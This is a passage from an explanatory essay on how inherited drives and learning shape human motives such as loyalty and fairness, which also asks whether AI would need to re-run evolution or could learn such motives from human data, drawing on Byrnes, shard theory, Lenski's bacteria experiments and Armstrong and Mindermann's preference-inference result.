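
Another predictor links learned concepts to the person's own feelings, such as real pain or tension. It learns only while the person is paying attention to those feelings. Someone absorbed in a novel may think about the hero's rage while feeling only mildly annoyed, and learning from such moments would make the link between the idea of rage and the bodily state unreliable.

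When the worker sees the friend turn pale, the social attention reflex briefly directs the worker's attention away from the worker's own body. The worker's concepts of feeling can then match the rest of the scene, which is mostly about the friend. The concept of fear becomes active because the worker has learned what frightened people look like. The predictor that learned from the worker's own fear then responds to the friend's fear. Its signal passes through a gate that opens only during the reflex, so the steering part can treat it as someone else's fear.

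The insult would reach the steering part by the same route. Once the worker understands the words, the colleague seems to feel contempt, and a rough version of that feeling, but not the words, reaches the steering part. Byrnes accepts the implication that social instincts can react directly only to what other people seem to feel, not to what they see or think.

### The compassion and spite circuit

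Byrnes next proposes a circuit that turns another person's apparent feelings into reward. The reward is roughly the product of how pleased or displeased the other person seems, whether they count as a friend or an enemy, and how much bodily arousal the encounter causes. If a friend's distress is −2, friendship is +1 and arousal is 1, the reward is −2, which is unpleasant. If the sufferer is instead an enemy (−1), the reward is +2. If the friend is also the boss, arousal may double, making it twice as unpleasant to witness the distress. The numbers are only for illustration, and Byrnes leaves open most of what makes someone a friend or an enemy.

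The same circuit could also make people want to be liked. It reacts strongly when a person makes eye contact or is spoken to, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about them. Someone whose circuit often fires at such moments will learn to want others to feel good about them in particular. *Social drives 1* therefore sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds, shown here for the worker and a colleague.

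| | The colleague is thinking of something else | The colleague is thinking of the worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | *Sympathy*: the worker wants the colleague to be happy | *Approval*: the worker wants the colleague's good opinion |
| **Enemy** | *Schadenfreude*: the worker wants the colleague to suffer | *Provocation*: the worker wants to pick a fight |

Genes need not specify these four separately, because all four are just groups of situations in which the same circuit gives reward. A small inherited difference could still change the balance between them. Byrnes imagines a woman who hardly reacts to people at the edge of her vision but reacts strongly to eye contact. She would grow up caring more about being admired than about other people's happiness.

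Sympathy for the friend may lead the worker to stay silent, while wanting the rest of the staff's good opinion may lead the worker to report. If Byrnes is right, much of the conflict between loyalty and fairness could come from a single circuit responding to different people. Loyalty and fairness would still be separate desires, since the worker learned them from different experiences and either could weaken without the other.

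### Helping or looking away

Sympathy can produce contradictory desires even when only one other person is involved. A friend's suffering is unpleasant for the worker, who can end that feeling by helping the friend or by no longer noticing the suffering. The worker may therefore want both to visit the friend that evening and to ignore the friend's calls. Both desires grow from the same drive, so they have the same evolutionary explanation.

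*Social drives 1* lists several ways of not noticing someone's distress besides thinking about something else. A person can come to see the sufferer as an enemy, as unimportant, as hardly a person, or as better off than they are. The worker might decide that the friend was always a bit of a crook. Each of these makes the sufferer's distress less unpleasant for the observer without reducing it, so the brain can learn them through reward, just as it learns to help.

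Byrnes thinks the real puzzle is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is approval, because people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. Anxiety can also force attention back to the problem, and love and the wish for company may keep people close to someone in trouble. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because whether the worker visits the friend or stays away, the strength of approval or love can explain it.

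### What neuroscientists have measured

Experiments support some of the components. Mice react defensively to a looming shape overhead, and Zador also cites monkeys raised without seeing any faces, which preferred faces when they first saw them. These results are evidence of inherited detectors. There is also evidence that animals help selectively. In one experiment Byrnes cites, rats freed other rats from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. He points out that this doesn't require anything like his circuit, since a happy rat may squeak in a way that other rats find rewarding.

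Nobody has found the compassion and spite circuit. Byrnes guesses that the social attention reflex is somewhere in the hypothalamus, though he has recently become less sure which side is more likely. He suggests finding the brainstem's face detector and then testing each group of cells it sends signals to. He is confident about the inherited detectors and the short-term predictors, and fairly confident about how the brain reads other people's feelings. He is much less sure of the circuit, which he calls speculative and "oversimplified at best". In May 2026 he rewrote much of the middle of the argument, partly to correct errors.

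The division between learning and steering is disputed, especially the claim that detailed wiring in the cortex starts out random. The theory is useful at this stage because it gives one possible way for a fixed circuit to affect learned motives, which others have argued genes can hardly do at all.

### Turner's argument and shard theory

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). He compares the genome to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of trees during training, but the programmer can't know beforehand where in the network it will be or what form it will take. The same limit applies to genes and the cortex, so Turner infers that genes cannot specify circuits that detect when someone is thinking about family, cheating on a partner or meeting a person of higher status.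 They can specify a detector for cute faces, because nerve cells from the eye arrive at predictable places.

Turner cites people blind from birth, whose brains are organised very differently, as evidence against the idea that human brains are similar enough for a concept such as "person" to end up in roughly the same place every time. If concern for others depended on a circuit that checks one location, blind people should lack it, and they do not. This is a strong argument against fixed locations, but it is weaker against Byrnes's predictors, which need no location in advance. A critical review of Turner's essay makes a similar point, that older parts of the brain can influence newer ones through signals from the body. Turner replied that he knew of no evidence that this gives genes access to abstract concepts. He put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events at 8%, then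 lowered it to 3%. Both figures are his judgement and do not come from an experiment.

Turner and Quintin Pope built *shard theory* partly on this argument. The theory holds that genes supply fairly simple reward circuits, and that a person's values are learned tendencies, or "shards", that become active in particular situations. A baby who gets reward from juice learns to reach for it, and later to ask for it and to go to the kitchen. The worker might have one shard that becomes active at the sight of the friend and another that becomes active when someone breaks the rules. Both would be active at the desk with the false invoices. Such a mind is likely to contain contradictions because experience builds its values piece by piece, and nothing ensures that they agree.

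### Heritability, examples and modules

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory treats the mind too much like a blank slate. His main evidence was *heritability*, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. He cited a 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 49%, and growing up in the same family usually made little difference. Studies have also found genetic influences on political, religious and moral attitudes. For many traits heritability increases with age, although one might expect experience to weaken the influence of genes.

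People disagree about how far to trust such figures. *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, includes complaints that people apply genetic scores built from one population to quite different ones. Even accurate figures would not settle the argument, because heritability is not a measure of how genes have their effect. A gene that made eye contact slightly more exciting could change whose approval a child seeks, which friends the child makes and how the child votes as an adult. Pope accepted that genes explain about half the variation in people's values and said that shard theory was about the mechanism. Byrnes suggests that heritability rises with age because people gradually find the ideas and ways of life that suit their inherited rewards.

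Heritability can also miss what everyone inherits. The number of legs people have is barely heritable, because nearly everyone has two and most exceptions are due to accidents. If all humans inherit the same capacity for loyalty, twin studies will not detect it.

Miller also argued that Turner's reasoning would rule out the evolution of hearts and spines. Miller is right that genes need no foresight, since selection keeps the variants that build better hearts. However, a heart grows from the same tissue in the same place in everyone, unlike a concept learned from experience, so the comparison doesn't explain how an inherited circuit could find the concept.

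Genes could perhaps specify a few examples or tests and let the brain find whatever fits them. A newly hatched gosling follows the first large moving thing it sees, which is usually its mother, although nothing in its genes describes her. People might similarly treat the faces they saw most often in infancy as family. Turner accepts that genes can do this, but doubts that it locates the concept of family that an adult reasons with. This may not matter for the worker, because a rough connection to the people one grew up with, extended by learning, could produce strong family loyalty without any circuit for the word "family". Death is a harder case. Genes might specify it as whatever follows severe illness and leaves others unable to act, but children often have to be told that death is bad, which suggests that fear of it is at least partly learned.

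Evolutionary psychologists usually start with the problem a motive solved and later ask how genes build it. Many think the mind contains many *modules*, inherited mechanisms each specialised for one task, such as recognising relatives, detecting cheats or choosing a mate. Pietraszewski (2021), in *Toward a computational theory of social groups*, proposes that people use a small set of basic elements to represent all groups in conflict. If these elements are inherited, a child wouldn't have to learn from scratch what taking sides means.

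The case for modules is strongest where a specific ability appears early and in much the same form across very different upbringings. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who helped found evolutionary psychology, add that genes can rely on regularities in the world without encoding them. Lungs, for example, need suitable air to develop properly, but they don't learn their shape from it. These regularities also make modules hard to identify. If every child meets friends, cheats and rivals, a general learning system with a few social rewards might develop much the same abilities as an inherited module.

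### Self-deception as a test

Self-deception is a useful test because it appears to require genes to do something very sophisticated. Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, since a liar who believes the lie gives fewer signs of lying. He later developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel. Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argued more broadly that people hide selfish motives from themselves so they can pursue them while appearing generous.

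Suppose the worker stays silent to keep a useful ally but sincerely believes the reason is kindness. In the strongest version of the strategic account, some part of the brain registers the real motive, works out that it would look bad and keeps it from awareness. That part would need access to abstract concepts such as reputation and hypocrisy, which Turner thinks genes cannot provide.

Byrnes's account needs no such mechanism. He argues that the brain forms beliefs by learning to predict what happens, so wanting something to be true doesn't directly make a person believe it. But reward affects where people direct their attention. If thinking about the missing money is unpleasant, the worker learns to think about something else, never opens the second folder of invoices, and ends up with a kinder view of the friend than the evidence supports, without any part of the brain having planned the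 deception.

The accounts differ most clearly when there is nobody to deceive. Some people avoid a medical test because they dread the result, even though an early diagnosis could save them. Byrnes's account predicts this directly, while under the strategic account it must be a side effect of a socially useful habit. Evidence that people deceive themselves more when they expect to have to persuade someone, even when the truth is no more unpleasant, would support the strategic account. Flattering beliefs about oneself do not distinguish the two accounts very well, because approval makes these beliefs pleasant whether or not anyone is listening.

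The disagreement may also be smaller than it seems. Von Hippel and Trivers themselves count a biased search for information as self-deception, and selection could have favoured a side effect of ordinary learning because it made people more convincing. Evolution would then have adjusted the strength of a few rewards, and strategic self-deception would require no inherited knowledge of hypocrisy. This explanation seems simpler, but it has not been tested.

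### How compact the inherited part could be

In all these accounts, the inherited part has to fit within the genome's 750 megabytes, which must also specify the rest of the body. Shard theory implies the smallest inherited part, made up of some reward circuits, a learning system and settings that control how different regions learn. Byrnes's theory requires more, since he expects dozens of innate drives, each with its own circuit. He has guessed that describing the reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of simplified computer code. Five thousand lines of 50 characters each would come to 250 kilobytes, about one three-thousandth of the genome's capacity, though nobody knows how efficiently DNA encodes such circuits.

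If the mind contains many specialised modules, the description would be longer, perhaps much longer. The genomic bottleneck does not rule this out, because short rules can build a module, and modules may share components. The description would still be far shorter than one of an adult's motives. Byrnes guesses that listing everything one adult likes and wants would take millions or billions of lines. Almost all of those likes and wants come from experience, though the inherited part influences which experiences matter. No one has written out the inherited part under any of these theories, so any estimate of its size is a guess.

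## Whether evolution would have to be re-run

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce the inherited part of human motivation, however compact that part is. The claim that no algorithm can simulate this history combines three ideas: that a second run of evolution would produce a different result, that simulating it would take too much computing power, and that no computer could simulate it even with unlimited power. Each can be true without the others. For example, a program can simulate a lottery draw in a fraction of a second, but it will almost never draw last week's winning numbers.

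### Replaying the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the best-known argument that a second run would end elsewhere. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it play again. He predicted that any replay would lead evolution "down a pathway radically different from the road actually taken" (quoted in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*). He was writing about the history of life, not what computers can do. Gould sometimes imagined restarting from identical conditions and sometimes from slightly different ones, as Blount, Lenski and Losos note in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (2018), but in both versions the outcome depends on events that did not have to happen.

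Gould regretted that nobody could perform the experiment, but biologists now perform small versions of it. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold. They also freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them years later.

The 12 populations evolved alike in many respects. All of them came to grow faster and have larger cells, and many of the same genes mutated, though seldom in exactly the same way. But they differed in their use of citrate, another possible food in the liquid, which *E. coli* normally cannot take in when oxygen is present. No population used it for more than 30,000 generations. By generation 31,500, a few cells in one population could, and their descendants eventually made that population several times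 larger. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that none of the other 11 populations had gained this ability.

The mutation might have been extremely rare but equally likely at any time, or earlier mutations in that one population might have made it possible. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes three experiments that tested these explanations by restarting the population from frozen samples of different ages and waiting for new citrate users to evolve.

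| How the bacteria grew | Restarts from before generation 20,000 | New citrate users | Restarts from generation 20,000 or later | New citrate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original liquid, for about 3,700 generations | 12 | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| On plates with only citrate as food, for 59 days | 40 | 0 | 300 | 5 |
| The same, with many more cells, for 45 days | 800 | 0 | 2,000 | 8 |

If the mutation had been equally likely at any time, some citrate users should have come from the early samples too. The largest experiment was inconclusive by itself (p = 0.08), partly because one sample from generation 20,000 produced two of its eight citrate users. But the three experiments combined gave a clear result (p < 0.0001), so the ability depended on the population's earlier history. Even the later samples produced the ability in fewer than 1% of restarts.

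According to later work reviewed by Blount and colleagues, the ability to use citrate would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor. It became harmful once the bacteria had adapted to glucose, their main food, and slightly useful again after further mutations. The same change could therefore spread or disappear depending on when it occurred.

Critics think the experiment made citrate use look rarer than it is. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) put bacteria under prolonged pressure to live on citrate and obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within about a dozen generations. Blount and colleagues reply that this took intense selection for one trait. Both points seem right, and together they limit what contingency can show about motives, because a trait that rarely evolves on its own may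 be fairly easy to produce by deliberate selection.

### Convergence

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Gould's, that something very like a human was inevitable. In *Evolution*, Conway Morris (2010) collects cases of *convergence*, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. The frogs of Madagascar and those of Asia, for example, independently evolved similar burrowing, tree-dwelling and torrent-dwelling forms. He accepts that the citrate result is a case of contingency but calls it "of only parochial relevance", because most other microbes can already use citrate.

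A list of convergences can't show how often evolution fails to converge, and Blount and colleagues say that this frequency is hard to measure. They surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that closely related populations often evolve in similar ways, while populations with longer separate histories more often differ. In one experiment, bacteria from Lenski's 12 populations differed widely in fitness on a new sugar, maltose, but were all about equally fit after 1,000 generations on it, though their genes may still have differed. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* reports both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in *E. coli* that starve for long periods. Parallelism and contingency can occur together because a mutation that depends on an earlier one will still recur if the earlier one does.

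Similar needs can also lead to different mechanisms. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both dig grubs out of dead wood, but the woodpecker uses its beak and the aye-aye uses its teeth and a long finger. If motives evolve in the same way, a second run that produced intelligent social animals would probably give them some way of favouring allies and some way of dealing with cheats. It is much less certain that these would resemble loyalty and fairness closely enough for a worker to feel torn between them. A close resemblance would be more likely if the run started from early apes than from worms.

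### Yudkowsky and Soares on kindness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that human morals are contingent in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book about superintelligence. Their main example is empathy. Early human ancestors needed to predict one another, partly to tell friends from those about to betray them. Brains are very hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own brain as a model because it worked much like everyone else's. It could imagine itself in another's position and see what it would think.

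This pretending overlapped somewhat with the ancestor's own feelings. Someone who sees a rock fall on another person's toe imagines the pain and winces. Yudkowsky and Soares call this a "glorious accident", though they offer the story as a guess and say the true history is probably more complicated. If they are right, the overlap could also help explain a contradiction. A worker who imagines the friend's thoughts to judge whether the friend will retaliate may also come to feel some of the friend's fear, so an ability useful for self-defence produces sympathy for a possible enemy.

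Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a neural network in training can't take this shortcut because it doesn't begin with a humanlike brain. It has no toes and no pain, so it has to learn about people from scratch, as things unlike itself. They think even evolved aliens might lack general kindness. Aliens that were good at mathematics before they began living in large groups might have evolved precise instincts about kinship, caring for one individual as a 50% relative and another as a 12.5% relative, and never felt warmth towards strangers. Similarly, a robot arm works without soft skin or the blood that every biological arm needs.

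Human values also depend on contingent cultural history. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that slavery would have mostly ended when it did without Christian universalism, the belief that one God made all people and gave them equal standing. That belief may have spread partly because its followers sent missionaries abroad. Nobody can check what would have happened otherwise, but the claim fits the earlier point that much of what people count as fair is learned.

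The essay gives good reasons to doubt that a mind built for unrelated purposes would become kind by itself, and argues from them that rushing to build superintelligence is dangerous. Those reasons are less decisive for a model trained on human writing, which does not have to arrive at human morals independently. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this case briefly and expect an AI trained partly to predict human text to be even less likely than an alien to develop universal kindness, since it would acquire its goals by a different route. But the maltose experiment shows that a different route can lead to the same result. Their empathy argument is harder to answer. Like Steven Byrnes's theory of sympathy, it depends on the observer's own feelings, so on either account a system with nothing like fear would lack something that human sympathy uses.

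### How much computing a second run would take

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated how much computation it would take to simulate the evolution of nervous systems. They started with the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects, gave each one 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly has, and multiplied the resulting 10²⁴ neurons by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from about 1 arithmetic operation per second in a very coarse model to about 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation would have to run 10⁹ times faster than real time.

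The computer would therefore need 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ operations per second with the coarsest model and 10⁴⁴ with the most detailed. (Shulman and Bostrom give the lower figure as 10³¹, but this seems to be a slip, because their own inputs give 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶. Shulman and Bostrom noted that ordinary computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so another century at that rate would make them only 10¹⁵ times faster.

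Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at one time perform about 10²⁵ operations per second, and multiplied this by the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared to get 10⁴¹ operations. Shulman and Bostrom's coarsest model gives nearly the same total, about 3 × 10⁴¹, from 10³⁴ operations per second for a year. The largest AI training runs up to 2025 used several times 10²⁶ operations, which is short of Cotra's total by a factor of more than a hundred trillion.

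Both estimates were part of an argument about when machines might become as intelligent as people, and Cotra gave hers a weight of only 10% in her forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky objected that the computation evolution used is a poor guide to what engineers will need, because engineers will use different methods. This is a strong objection to a forecast of machine intelligence, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to re-run evolution, because a re-run would have to use something like evolution's method.

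Someone breeding software for intelligence could still avoid much of evolution's waste. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and that nobody knows which. They also think a simple artificial environment would probably be better for evolving intelligence than a faithful copy of nature.

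Someone who wants human motives can save less computation this way. Parasites are irrelevant to abstract reasoning, but they may be one reason people feel disgust. Hunger, illness and long childhoods may likewise have shaped what people expect from friends. A simulation without them would need less computation but would be less likely to produce anything like the worker's conflict. A simulation that included them would also need computation for bodies and surroundings, which the figures above leave out.

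The figures also cover only one run. Shulman and Bostrom point out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, however unlikely this was. Even if it happened on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the observers there would see the same success in their past. One success is therefore poor evidence about how many runs it would take. The same problem applies to motives. If Gould is right, a simulator might have to repeat the whole process many times before a humanlike conscience appeared.

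Starting the simulation later in evolution would require less computation. The human and chimpanzee lines separated roughly 6 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom put the total number of human neurons before farming at under 10¹⁸. Using that number for the whole period, with 1 to 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, gives about 2 × 10³² to 2 × 10³⁵ operations, at least 500,000 times fewer than Cotra's total. But the programmer would first need an accurate simulated ape, which would already have many of the motives the simulation was supposed to explain.

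A faithful re-run is therefore far beyond existing computers, and the argument from the amount of computation required is the strongest of the three for now. But that argument depends on the state of technology, and Shulman and Bostrom never claim that a re-run is impossible.

### Whether evolution is computable at all

In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argue that no laws of motion can describe evolution the way they describe planets. To write such a law, a physicist must first list the quantities that can change, such as position and speed, but evolution keeps adding to the list. For example, when the lungs of some ancient fish became swim bladders, which control how high a fish floats, they also created a new place for worms or bacteria to live. According to the paper, nobody could have listed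 this possibility beforehand, so nobody could have written the law.

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Kauffman extended this argument to AI in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, prop up a window or serve as a weapon, and no list of its uses is ever complete. They conclude that no algorithm can handle a list like this. In their view, only organisms can find really new uses for things, because organisms have goals of their own. They also argue that evolution without such organisms would not be truly open-ended.

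In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that mathematics cannot model such systems well enough to run them on a computer. If this is correct, it goes further than the argument about evolution, because it counts against copying the finished human mind as well as against repeating its evolution.

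Those who think minds and evolution are computable can reply that a simulation needs rules for how the parts behave, and that the uses follow without being listed. In simulations from the 1990s, the computer scientist Karl Sims selected virtual creatures for speed. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that travelled by falling over, a method Sims had not listed, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020). Roli and his co-authors could answer that Sims still supplied the physics and the goal, so nothing outside his program could matter. But real fish also live under fixed physical laws, and no one listed the uses of a swim bladder for them.

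The disagreement is therefore about whether physical laws, applied to every particle, would produce everything that happens in biology. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If so, evolution on Earth is computable in principle. Deutsch's principle is widely accepted among physicists who work on computation, but it is an unproven conjecture about the physical world. It also doesn't imply that the simulation is practical, and Shulman and Bostrom describe the computation needed for complete microphysical accuracy as "utterly infeasible".

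A simpler objection to using these arguments against AI is that a simulation of evolution only has to produce a possible history. Longo and his co-authors show at most that nobody can work out evolution's future in advance. A simulation does not have to do that, just as a program that shuffles cards does not have to predict how a particular dealer will shuffle. Landgrebe and Smith have a stronger case against repeating the actual history of human ancestors, because small errors in the starting conditions would grow and nobody has a record of those conditions. But that attempt would fail for lack of information, even if every step were computable.

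### What small simulations have evolved

Simulated evolution has already produced some of the ingredients of conflicting motives. Markus Waibel, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller (2011), in *A quantitative test of Hamilton's rule for the evolution of altruism*, simulated groups of small robots that pushed food to a nest. A robot could keep the credit for an item or share it with the others in its group. Robots with more credit were more likely to pass on their "genes", the numbers that set the connections in their simple neural networks. The researchers varied how much a robot gave up by sharing, how much the others gained and how closely related the robots were. After hundreds of generations, altruism had evolved where Hamilton's rule predicted it would.

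Sara Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) studied the opposite tendency in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. Their robots could emit blue light and see the light of others. At first they flashed at random, but once they had evolved to find food they gathered around it, so their light revealed where the food was. Since they were competing for the food, selection soon favoured robots that flashed less near it. They never stopped completely, because as the light became less informative, robots gained less by hiding it.

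In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto studied drives instead of behaviour. They placed a learning agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only time spent without hunger counted towards its fitness, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried many reward signals, let agents learn from each for a lifetime and compared the results. The best signal penalised thirst as well as hunger, even though drinking did not itself count towards fitness. The researchers searched through the signals directly instead of breeding them over generations, but the result shows how selection for one thing could give an animal a drive towards another.

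None of these systems has the worker's conflict. Waibel's robots faced opposed selection pressures, but a network that shares food in some cases and keeps it in others may contain a single rule. Mitri's robots used one another's signals and hid their own, but these are not opposite acts in the same situation. Singh's agent comes closest, because hunger and thirst can send it to different corners, but its motives are far simpler than loyalty or fairness. The experiments do show that selection run on a computer can produce social behaviour and useful drives, and that some broad results, such as altruism among close relatives, can arise without anything like the real history of life.

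### Copying the result

Wild *E. coli* can gain the ability to use citrate much faster than Lenski's bacteria did. Blount mentions strains from farms and clinics that carry a *plasmid*, a small separate piece of DNA, with a gene for bringing citrate into the cell. They presumably got it from another species. Because the gene had already evolved elsewhere, these strains did not need 31,500 generations or the right earlier mutations.

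The strongest reply to the claim that an AI would need to repeat human evolution is that a developer might copy the product of evolution without repeating its history. This might be possible even if a second run would produce a different result, require too many resources and be impossible to compute. Shulman and Bostrom argue similarly that the evolution of intelligence shows one way to produce it, but not that this is the only way or the easiest.

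The reply assumes that a motive is separate from its origin. A philosopher might define human loyalty as something only descendants of human ancestors can have, which would rule out any copy, but that definition would not help anyone predict whether an AI agent will shield a colleague who steals.

It also assumes that the recipient can use what it receives. One gene was enough for *E. coli* because the bacterium could already digest citrate once it was inside the cell. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that an AI is in a similar position. They argue that developers can't just raise an AI like a child, because human culture had its effects through the details of human brains, and a different species would have reacted differently to the same events. This objection is serious, but it doesn't establish how much a network would need to have in common with a brain, or whether training could supply the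 missing parts.

Finally, the copied material has to contain the evolved product itself. A bacterium can use a gene carried on a plasmid but not a written description of that gene. Human writing is harder to classify. A diary entry about a betrayed friend describes loyalty, but the writer's loyalty also helped produce it, and a network may be able to learn from it both as a description of loyalty and as a product of it.

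## What human data reveals about motives and what it leaves out

Loyalty to a friend can leave traces beyond the worker's diary. The company's files show that nobody queried the invoices, the employer may survey staff on how willing they are to report misconduct, and researchers could scan a volunteer's brain while the volunteer thinks through the same dilemma. Each of these records captures part of a motive, and a model trained on them can learn only what they contain.

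### Four kinds of record

Text is by far the largest source, and the only one in which people regularly explain themselves. A letter to an advice columnist can set out both sides of an inner conflict, and a novel can follow one for years. But most writing reaches a model in fragments. Developers collect much of it from the internet, and *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) points out that engineers don't know exactly who contributed each item or what prompted it. So if one forum post defends a friend and another defends the rules, it is hard to tell whether one torn person wrote both or two people disagree.

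Records of choices keep better track of who did what. Many psychology experiments, like those used to train the Centaur model, follow each participant through a long series of choices and also record the rejected options. But these records don't include the reasons for the choices. Surveys can partly separate loyalty from fear by changing one detail at a time, as Waytz and colleagues did by varying how close the offender was to the respondent, though the answers are then about imagined offences.

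Brain recordings come closest to showing the mechanism behind motives, but they are scarce and low-resolution. The most common method for studying human decisions, functional magnetic resonance imaging, measures changes in blood oxygen over several seconds in small blocks of tissue, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. A single brain region takes part in many mental activities, so extra activity there does not identify a motive. The hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes places the innate drives, are particularly hard to scan because they are small and deep inside the head.

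### Why people's own explanations can mislead

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know why they did something, even when they confidently give a reason. In one of their studies, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right and 12% chose the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an outsider would, using common beliefs about what usually causes such behaviour.

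Critics have narrowed this conclusion. Ben Newell and David Shanks pointed out in 2014 that the shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and, finding no difference, preferred the last one they saw. If so, position had no direct influence, and the shoppers' denials were less mistaken than they look. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts fairly accurately while doing a task, but less accurately when asked for their reasons later. Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a good deal about what they feel and pay attention to. The worker's report of feeling torn is therefore better evidence than the worker's account of which motive led to the choice.

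People also assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and they are partly blind to their own biases, according to evidence cited in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A model trained on such accounts will learn which reasons people give. It may become very good at explaining why someone stayed silent, for example, while learning little about what caused the silence.

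### What people seldom write down

A diary may record that the worker snapped at the friend but not that the worker had slept only four hours. People mention their bodies mainly when something is wrong or dramatic, so they write far more about racing hearts than about mild hunger or ordinary tiredness. Yet such states can affect motives, as bodily arousal does in Byrnes's theory. Two workers who find the same invoices and have equally close friends could choose differently because one of them is exhausted. A model that has access only to the text can learn how often each choice occurs, but it can't predict which worker will make it.

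Some people also write far more than others. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of that group's tweets. English accounts for a little under half of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use to train models, but fewer than one in five people speak it. This imbalance matters because people interpret behaviour differently. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

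People who write a lot presumably have much the same inherited drives as people who write nothing, so the available text may contain traces of everyone's drives. How people weigh loyalty against fairness probably varies more, and a model will tend to learn the weighting common among frequent writers.

### The dieter's cake

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even an observer who knew what a person would do in every possible situation could not deduce what the person wants. Their result concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour.

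A *policy*, π, specifies what the person does in each situation. A *reward function*, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving every act in every situation a number between −1 and 1. (It is different from the reward signal that trains a brain or a network.) A *planner*, *p*, turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's intelligence, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function fit the policy if *p*(*R*) = π. The observer knows π and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

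A dieter at a party eats a slice of cake. At least three explanations fit.

| The dieter | Reward for eating | Reward for declining | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is rational and wants the cake | 1 | 0 | Picks the act with the highest reward |
| Is perverse and wants to avoid the cake | −1 | 0 | Picks the act with the lowest reward |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule "eat cake at parties" |

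Watching the dieter for longer doesn't help. If he refuses cake at work the next day, the rational version gets a reward of 1 for refusing, the perverse version gets −1, and the rule-follower gets another rule. Every reward function fits every policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it has serious consequences for a machine that tries to serve the dieter. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

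Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the facts, does not solve this problem either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits can generate the whole policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three explanations of the dieter's behavior amounts to the policy plus a line or two of code, so all three are close to the minimum length.

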